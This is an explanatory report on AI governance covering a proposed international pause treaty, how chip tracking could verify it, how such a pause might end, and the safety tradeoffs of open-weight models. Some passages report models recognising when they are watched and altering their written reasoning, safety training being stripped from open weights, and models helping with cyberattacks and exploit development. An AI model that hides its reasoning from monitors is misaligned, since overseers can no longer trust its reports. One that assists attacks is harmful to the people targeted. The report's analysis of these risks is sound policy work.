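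These limits would not stay effective for long if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to five after one year and to less than one chip after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the drafters consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, the equivalent of roughly two years' progress. Some approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips.

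For this reason the treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend these only as necessary. Their reasoning is sound if the aim is to hold capabilities still for decades. For a pause of a year or two, a limit on computation alone might prevent most of the progress.

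Governments could instead limit what models are able to do. The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the examples of systems that can copy themselves without help, do much of today's mental work or carry out serious cyberattacks. Such limits would follow the danger more closely than limits on computing operations. But nobody has yet defined these abilities well enough to stop a determined developer from evading the limits, and a developer may discover only after training a model that it exceeds them.

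### Who would have to join

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which could admit other powerful states later. The drafters think that if the United States paused alone, the next developer might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but had no way to restrain anyone else, catching up might take a couple of years. The drafters therefore want every country to join eventually, and would offer hesitant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, they would turn to sanctions.

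*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, argues that such an agreement probably couldn't work without a world government. It compares a country that kept developing AI to a tax haven. Governments agree that tax havens harm them but have never eliminated them, and a country that developed advanced AI on its own might gain far more than any tax haven does. The comparison is weaker while frontier training needs thousands of scarce chips, because a small country can become a tax haven by changing its laws but can't make advanced chips that way. If training becomes cheap, the comparison will be much closer.

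### How the parties would check on one another

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance. It assumes that both governments want an agreement, but that either might use the full resources of a state to evade it.

They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Intelligence agencies may miss a hidden data centre, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so several small data centres could replace a large one. The supply of AI chips is the easiest point of control because the supply chain is narrow and frontier training can't do without the chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and then make sure they stay where their owners keep them.

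Chips already in use are harder to find. MIRI's draft agreement would look for them by combining supply records, electricity use data, intelligence, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. It would not rely on owners to declare their chips, because each government would assume the other was hiding some.

A chip could also help prove its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But the chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in its place.

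| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | How many chips a declared site has, and whether they stay there | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are computing |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | A chip whose key somebody has extracted |
| Running part of the declared work again | Whether the owner described that work truthfully | Work that the owner did not declare |
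| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one large model together | Training within one group, or by methods that exchange little data |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip's memory matches its declared work | Tampering by a skilled state |
| Tests in a sealed computing environment | That the model under test is the one in use | Dangerous abilities that the tests do not reveal |
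| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of almost any kind | Projects whose staff keep quiet |

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must also establish what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep accounts of their chips' activity and prove that too little time remains for a forbidden training run. These accounts would have to be nearly complete. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so to rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, the owner would have to account for all but 4 per cent of their time. A cheat could spread the run over a year, and the unexplained share would then have to be below a third of one per cent. Inspectors could check the accounts by rerunning some of the work, but only in a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets.

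Restricting the connections between chips requires less trust. When many chips train a large model together, they must exchange updates that can total hundreds of gigabytes, whereas answering a user's question requires sending only a little text. Inspectors could, for example, permit fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Operators would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But at the speed assumed above, 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about three months, so under the MIRI threshold the groups would have to be smaller or face other checks.

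Another possibility is a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared, and control which other chips it connects to, without revealing the owner's secrets. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They judged that most of the methods they examined needed years of development, but that more intrusive inspections could often replace missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to let foreign inspectors see more.

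Limits on algorithmic research would be the hardest part of an agreement to verify. A researcher can develop a better training method with modest equipment and write it down in a few pages. The MIRI drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which they find somewhat reassuring. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors could also require permitted training runs to use methods from an approved list, so that an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. These measures might expose a large programme, but they are much less likely to catch three people with a good idea, who might not need to test it on many chips until the agreement had ended.

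### The surveillance and power this requires

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. Stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing what people now regard as free speech. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which every citizen wears a device with cameras and microphones that officials can monitor. It also warns that a society might keep the habits of a police state after the pause ended, much as political attitudes in eastern Germany still reflect communist rule.

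The MIRI drafters accept that an authoritarian government could abuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. A private company could build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse.

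That comparison would persuade only someone who expects superintelligence soon and under such narrow control. The amount of surveillance needed would depend largely on how long the agreement lasted. Inspecting data centres and interviewing tens of thousands of specialists is far less intrusive than putting cameras on everybody. But the essay estimates that within about a decade, hardware progress could undo even a tenfold increase in the price of chips, so governments would have to watch more people the longer they kept dangerous training out of reach.

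### What would follow a breach

Verification exposes secret violations, but it doesn't stop a government that violates the agreement openly. Under the MIRI treaty, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it, wording that leaves room for sabotage or force. Export controls could be enough to stop a small country without its own chip industry, but sanctions against the United States or China would hurt everyone, and an attack on either could start a war between nuclear powers.

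Between those two, the most credible response would be for the injured party to resume its own work, which requires working chips. The drafters would let members keep their chips, partly so that people could go on using existing AI, and they acknowledge that a country which broke away might then build superintelligence before others could intervene. If members had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Others would then have much more time to respond, but the world would lose most of the AI it already uses.

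Engineers might eventually offer an alternative. Finke describes proposals for members to hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt the others' development by withholding a key. Without such keys, Finke expects large powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even this mild deterrent depends on verification. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for years with little damage to its reputation because no inspectors could expose it.

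### How it would end

In October 2025 a public statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The MIRI drafters present their treaty as a way to implement such a ban, and suggest more detailed conditions for lifting it. Researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project would carry out further development.

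Critics fear that nobody would ever agree such conditions had been met. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points out that researchers can't strictly prove that a new AI system is safe, particularly one that might hide its intentions. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. The essay estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. It also acknowledges that some moratoriums ended quickly, including those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. A pause on AI might end quickly or last, because people who fear for their jobs could want to keep it while companies and ministries pressed to end it.

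Finke examined eight earlier agreements and found that none sets out the conditions for ending it once its purpose has been achieved. They mostly regulate how a state may leave. Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members do not recognise its departure. An AI agreement could improve on these by including the conditions that must be met before the parties raise the limit on computation.

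| Condition for relaxing the limits | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
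| Progress in safety and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Conditions can also create bad incentives. If the limits were due to expire on a set date, developers would spend the last months preparing to expand. If the limits would be lifted only if there were no incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause one. Finke regards progress in safety and social preparation as the best guide to the real risk, but does not claim that anyone can yet define how much progress would be enough.

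Finke therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

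This design largely removes the risk of a pause that never ends, but a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke suggests the agreement could let a chosen group of members decide instead. The MIRI treaty's limits stay until the danger has passed, so disagreement would keep them in force.

Another reason to limit the agreement's term is that people may die waiting for cures that AI could bring sooner. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A rough calculation can weigh the deaths during a delay against the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of those alive. Even if AI could prevent all of these deaths, which is surely too optimistic, a year's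 delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who put that risk at 10 per cent and expected the delay to remove all of it would accept a delay of about 13 years.

A longer delay is acceptable if AI would save fewer lives, and a vastly longer one if future generations count equally. On that last assumption, Bostrom once calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. The acceptable delay is shorter if the extra time does little for safety. According to the essay on indefinite pauses, the benefits of waiting will probably diminish while the costs keep growing, which is a reason to review any pause regularly rather than to refuse to begin one.

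### Milder proposals

In July 2026, laboratory employees described competitive pressure in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Their account matters because they work for the companies whose behaviour the argument predicts. They confirmed the prediction but concluded that the American government should support a global effort.

Amodei adopted the phrase in September for a plan with three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen in that order, and Anthropic committed only to admitting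 the evaluators.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But America's lead over China may allow a delay of only about seven months, or 13 to 14 if measures against distillation keep working. Even by Amodei's own figures, a slowdown in the democracies alone might not provide enough time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He names the MIRI treaty as one possible model.

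In November Amodei added proposals for American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the most novel is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the period. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of such waiting periods. The median results below assume that developers apply each waiting period to every model while AI takes over AI research.

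| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's trial period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its main training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These numbers are all very uncertain, but they suggest that a modest rule about how developers use their models could cause a longer delay than a much-publicised pause in training. Such a rule would also be hard to check. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule and decides for itself what counts as safety work.

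Amodei also wants the law to slow capabilities directly. It could cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could block models that reach a certain ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second approach, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Lifland prefers caps on computing power. Officials can count chips, but researchers cannot yet reliably judge whether safeguards are good enough. Caps would have an even greater advantage in an agreement with China, since each government would suspect the other of judging its own models leniently.

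In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for a ceiling on superintelligence because people might be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even if alignment succeeds. Developers could raise the ceiling in stages, but would first have to show that people can monitor what a model is doing. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

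OpenAI would base the stages partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own results. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it in different ways, according to UA.News. Perplexity also can't be converted into a measure of how far a model surpasses people, so somebody would have to decide which value was too low. OpenAI has not said what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling, so an agreement could adopt the ceiling as an aim but would not yet have a means of enforcing it.

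### Washington and Beijing in November 2026

In September, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called it an "AI Dialogue". Its stated purpose was to exchange views, which does not oblige either country to limit anything, including superintelligence.

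On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific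 leaders' meeting the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

The MIRI drafters propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with measures that create trust and openness. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods would fit that first stage. Neither would let one government see how many chips the other has or what it is training, so both governments are still a long way from being able to verify a limit.

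Chips remain the main source of friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

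Export controls can help or hinder an agreement. Scher and Thiergart observe that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part in verification. The MIRI treaty would use the controls against countries that refuse to join, but the United States is now using them against China, whose signature the treaty would need most. The controls slow China down and give Washington something to offer in a negotiation. But if China responds by making more of its own chips, foreign inspectors could count those chips only with Beijing's consent. If the two governments ever want a verified limit, they will have to settle what happens to the controls once China agrees to it.

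## What open research does for safety, power and restraint

Limits on chips can hold back AI only while training a frontier model requires many chips and rare skills. Published research teaches more people those skills and shows them how to train models with fewer chips. Continuing research in the open therefore makes it more likely that others will continue too, though how much more likely depends on what developers publish.

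### What a developer can make open

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom treats openness as separate choices, each a matter of degree. A developer can publish its methods but keep its code private, or release a model without explaining how it was trained. The table lists six things that developers can share.

| What becomes public | Who gains what | Can the developer take it back? |
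|---|---|---|
| Ideas and papers | Anyone with the right training can learn a method, but needs chips to use it on a large scale | No, though the advantage fades as the field moves on |
| Code | Programmers can run, check and adapt it | No, though the developer can correct later versions |
| Training data | Researchers can see what a model learned from, and rivals can train on it | Not from people who have copied it |
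| Weights | Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model unobserved | No |
| Safety methods and test results | Other developers can adopt the methods, and the public can judge the risks | No, but it rarely has a reason to |
| Incident reports | Others can avoid the same failure, and attackers may learn of a weakness | No, but the danger passes once everyone has fixed the weakness |

A developer can't take back published papers or weights. Most of the dispute is about weights because anyone with a machine that can run them can use them as soon as they're downloaded, while someone who reads about a training method must still find chips, data and staff.

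People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that a fully open-source model comes with its training data and code, so that others could build a similar one. Most open-weight models come without these, so people can run and change them but can't check what data they were trained on.

### The case for openness

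On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, the German non-profit LAION, known for the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, published a petition against slowing AI research. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, called a slowdown "understandable but untenable". They predicted that companies and states would make advances "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to examine advanced systems.

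They asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to pay for a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Democratically elected institutions would oversee the centre, which would have at least 100,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for training. Researchers around the world could refine its open-source models and inspect the training data. Safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, would do the riskier work and publish their results.

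Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) described the plan as an alternative to the moratorium. The plan would have been hard to combine with a moratorium, because the centre could have passed the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours if each accelerator performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures for the petition, roughly a tenth as many as the pause letter collected.

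LAION's reply to the pause letter is only partly convincing. The letter concerned models more powerful than GPT-4, which hardly any public researchers could train, so a pause would have taken little away from them. Secret training by companies is a problem for an unenforced pause, but a public research centre wouldn't prevent it either. The centre would have helped by giving outsiders powerful models to study. The plan also contains an unresolved conflict, because the centre could do nothing about dangers it discovered in a model after releasing it, whereas a biological laboratory can publish what it learns about a virus and keep the virus locked up.

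Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, also from 2023, has 1,821 signatures. It acknowledges that people can abuse open models, but says that they can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". The signatories included the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, and staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. They said they held different views on how developers should release open-source AI, so the statement does not commit them to releasing every model.

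Defenders of openness often point to ordinary software. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) compares open AI to the Linux operating system, whose flaws a worldwide community finds and repairs. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, says in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, which also allows people to fix them. The comparison suits code better than weights. A programmer can read source code, find an error and send out a correction. Nobody can find a dangerous ability just by reading billions of parameters, and a corrected model does not replace the copies people already have.

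The benefit to safety research is easier to defend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does some of its research on open models because it needs access to the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says that a provider can't change or withdraw an open model once people are using it. Another team can therefore repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company may have changed or retired a closed one.

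Bostrom gives a reason to think outsiders help safety more than they help capability. Developers constantly find out whether their systems work but get much less feedback on whether the systems are safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct this bias. They may also be more willing to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it and the developer captures only part of the benefit.

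The other main argument is about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest reason for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, accuses Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get governments to outlaw open models and keep himself in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that LeCun compared this to Ottoman restrictions on Arabic printing. But Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and had called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

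Open models also give universities and poorer countries cheaper access to AI. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. A university with a small budget could save in the same way and keep its data on its own machines. But cheap access to a model does not give a university or country the ability to build one. Bostrom points out that if everybody has the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data matter more. Openness alone would therefore leave America's advantage in computing power in place, which is why LAION wanted public chips and the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* asks European governments to reserve publicly funded computing power for open-source research.

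China's government also presents itself as a supporter of openness. In September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", as Qi reports. Chinese companies' releases partly support this claim. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that their open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 from Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing models, more than the American share. Countries without a frontier developer of their own have good reason to value open models, because no foreign company can switch them off.

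However, the slogan does not oblige Beijing to release anything, and openness suits companies that are behind and want customers abroad. These companies also keep some models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface the company controls.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has called for more American open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, or it will cede open models to China. This is the argument that others will continue anyway, applied to releasing models rather than to research. It has the same weakness, since an American model helps only if it is safer and people choose it over the Chinese ones.

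### Safeguards that people can remove

A company that runs a closed model can screen requests, close an abuser's account and repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that after such a release the model is "entirely out of your hands". He also said that the open models available at the time posed relatively limited risks.

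Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Testers of recent models have hardly needed to do this. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied when the testers asked a few more times. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 assisted with attacks without objection.

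CAISI also found signs that GLM-5.2 is better than other Chinese open models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. This resistance is useful when a business offers the model to its customers, but it does little against someone who can retrain the model.

A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model stripped of its refusals would have less dangerous knowledge to reveal. This is more promising for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Someone with the weights could still train the model on the missing material, though this would take expertise and effort. AISI thinks that combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that none of them guarantees safety.

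### How openness shortens a lead

In his paper, Bostrom looks further ahead, to AI at least as capable as people. He judges openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. He defines openness to include releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific insights freely. He thinks this would probably speed up AI somewhat, but he is more worried that it would bring competitors closer together, since more of them would be near the front if they all had the same methods.

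A close race makes it harder to pause. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six months of safety work after everything else is ready. A developer seven months ahead of a rival can do that work and still be a month ahead. If openness has cut its lead to four months, it ends up two months behind, provided the rival skips the safety work. A close race also discourages any safety measure that makes an AI less effective. Bostrom's example is a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a large lead could use without falling behind.

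Openness also increases the chance that someone will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each developer near the frontier has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to do so. With three developers, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. With 20 developers, it is 88 per cent.

But Bostrom also argues that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, and that developers have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. He is sceptical that multiple AI systems would keep one another in check, because developers who use the same published code may build the same flaw into all of them. He tentatively concludes that openness about science and code is good in the near term but probably increases the risk to humanity's survival if it continues until the final stages of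 AI development.

A developer could therefore publish at first and stop later. But Bostrom notes that this would defeat one purpose of openness, since a developer that can stop whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share anything. The industry has become less open anyway. When he wrote, the big companies regularly published their latest work, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. By October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models on a widely used comparison site were all closed, according to *Media Monitor*.

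The argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety. If the leader would instead use the time to make its models more capable or to dominate everyone else, shortening the lead does little harm to safety and may protect people from a monopoly. Someone who distrusts all the leading companies can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning about races and still prefer openness.

Open research makes restraint harder, because the more developers publish, the more actors can continue when one of them stops. If a leading developer stops, followers have no new models of its to copy, but those that learn from its papers and code already have much of what they need to reach its level, and may not slow down until they do. Publishing research on the grounds that others will continue anyway therefore makes it more likely that they will.

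Published training methods matter more here than weights do. Open weights let people use and adapt an existing model, and rivals can distill from it, but building a much better one still takes many chips. Open weights could make a worldwide pause easier to accept, since nobody would lose the models they already had.

### What secrecy costs

Defenders of openness reply that secrecy also drives the race, because a side that can't see whether the other has stopped may assume it hasn't. As long as American developers keep their best models private, foreign governments and most of the American public have to guess what those models can do.

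Secrecy can also hide danger. OpenAI's testing suggested that GPT-6 Astra was much better behaved than its predecessor, as the share of misaligned results on one internal test fell from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the company also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model could recognise when it was being watched and alter its explanations. Outsiders would have formed a much more favourable impression if OpenAI had published only the improved score.

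These are good reasons for developers to disclose what they are training, what their models can do and what has gone wrong, but weaker reasons to release weights or training methods. A rival that downloads a model can learn what the developer could do when the model was finished, but not what the developer is training now.

Disclosing capabilities can also be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take more risks when they can see how close the race is, and Bostrom expects such disclosure to have mixed effects. Much depends on whether rivals can act together on what they learn. A team that learns a competitor is close behind has a reason to hurry, but if the two have an agreement, the same information can show that the competitor is keeping its word.

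### How much danger open models add

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the danger they add beyond that of closed models or older technology. A model that describes a poison adds little risk if the same information is in any library, even if its answer looks alarming. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. The right-hand column below illustrates them with cyberattacks.

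| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals with modest skills use an open model to break into company networks |
| Assess the risk without open models | They can buy hacking tools, or misuse a closed model until its provider stops them |
| Assess existing defences | Security updates, network monitoring and the screening of closed models |
| Show what open models add | Cheap help with attacks that no provider can observe or cut off |
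| Judge how hard it is to defend against the added risk | This depends on whether defenders repair weaknesses before attackers use them |
| State assumptions and uncertainties | Success against a simulated network may not carry over to a well-defended one |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had examined different steps in assessing risk. Their conclusion describes the evidence available at the time and does not show that open models were safe.

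The evidence on cyberattacks is now stronger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. This is direct evidence for the fourth step, although it does not show how many criminals will do the same or how much more they could do with an open model than with other tools.

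The method also depends on what a developer compares its model with. If the developer uses the best open model already available, each new release will seem to add very little, even when a series of releases adds a great deal. A comparison with a world in which no such model was open would show the total, but one developer can't undo earlier releases by withholding its own model.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cybernews reports that the company did so because it had no access to a sufficiently capable frontier model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated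 because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Restricting the best models can therefore leave honest defenders without them, but giving vetted defenders access to closed models would also solve that problem.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between a closed model and an equally capable open one determines how long defenders have to prepare. AISI measured this delay with 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated computer networks. One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. On the simulated networks, it progressed about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

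| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The estimates come from different tests, so the table does not show that the gap in cyber capability narrowed in July and widened again by October. Public benchmarks may also understate the delay, because developers can tune their models to perform well on them. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try every way to get their best performance.

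An average can also hide a sudden jump. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and a delay of six to seven months puts it level with closed models from January or February, before that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Kimi K3 well behind the latest closed models. Open models may yet make the same jump, but AISI says its results do not predict whether they will.

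If the delay stays at about half a year, a company that keeps a dangerous model closed protects the public for roughly that long. This gives some support to the argument that withholding models is pointless because others will release theirs. But if the company published its own weights, there would be no delay, and defenders would lose the time they need to repair their systems.

The same low prices that help universities also help attackers. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

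### Publishing some things and withholding others

Many researchers favour selective openness, under which developers would publish what makes AI safer and withhold some of what makes it more capable. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good as long as it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and how it governs itself.

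*Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies the idea to weights by proposing several levels of release, chosen based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It also found large differences in developers' safety practices and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model. Official rules have gaps too. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones.

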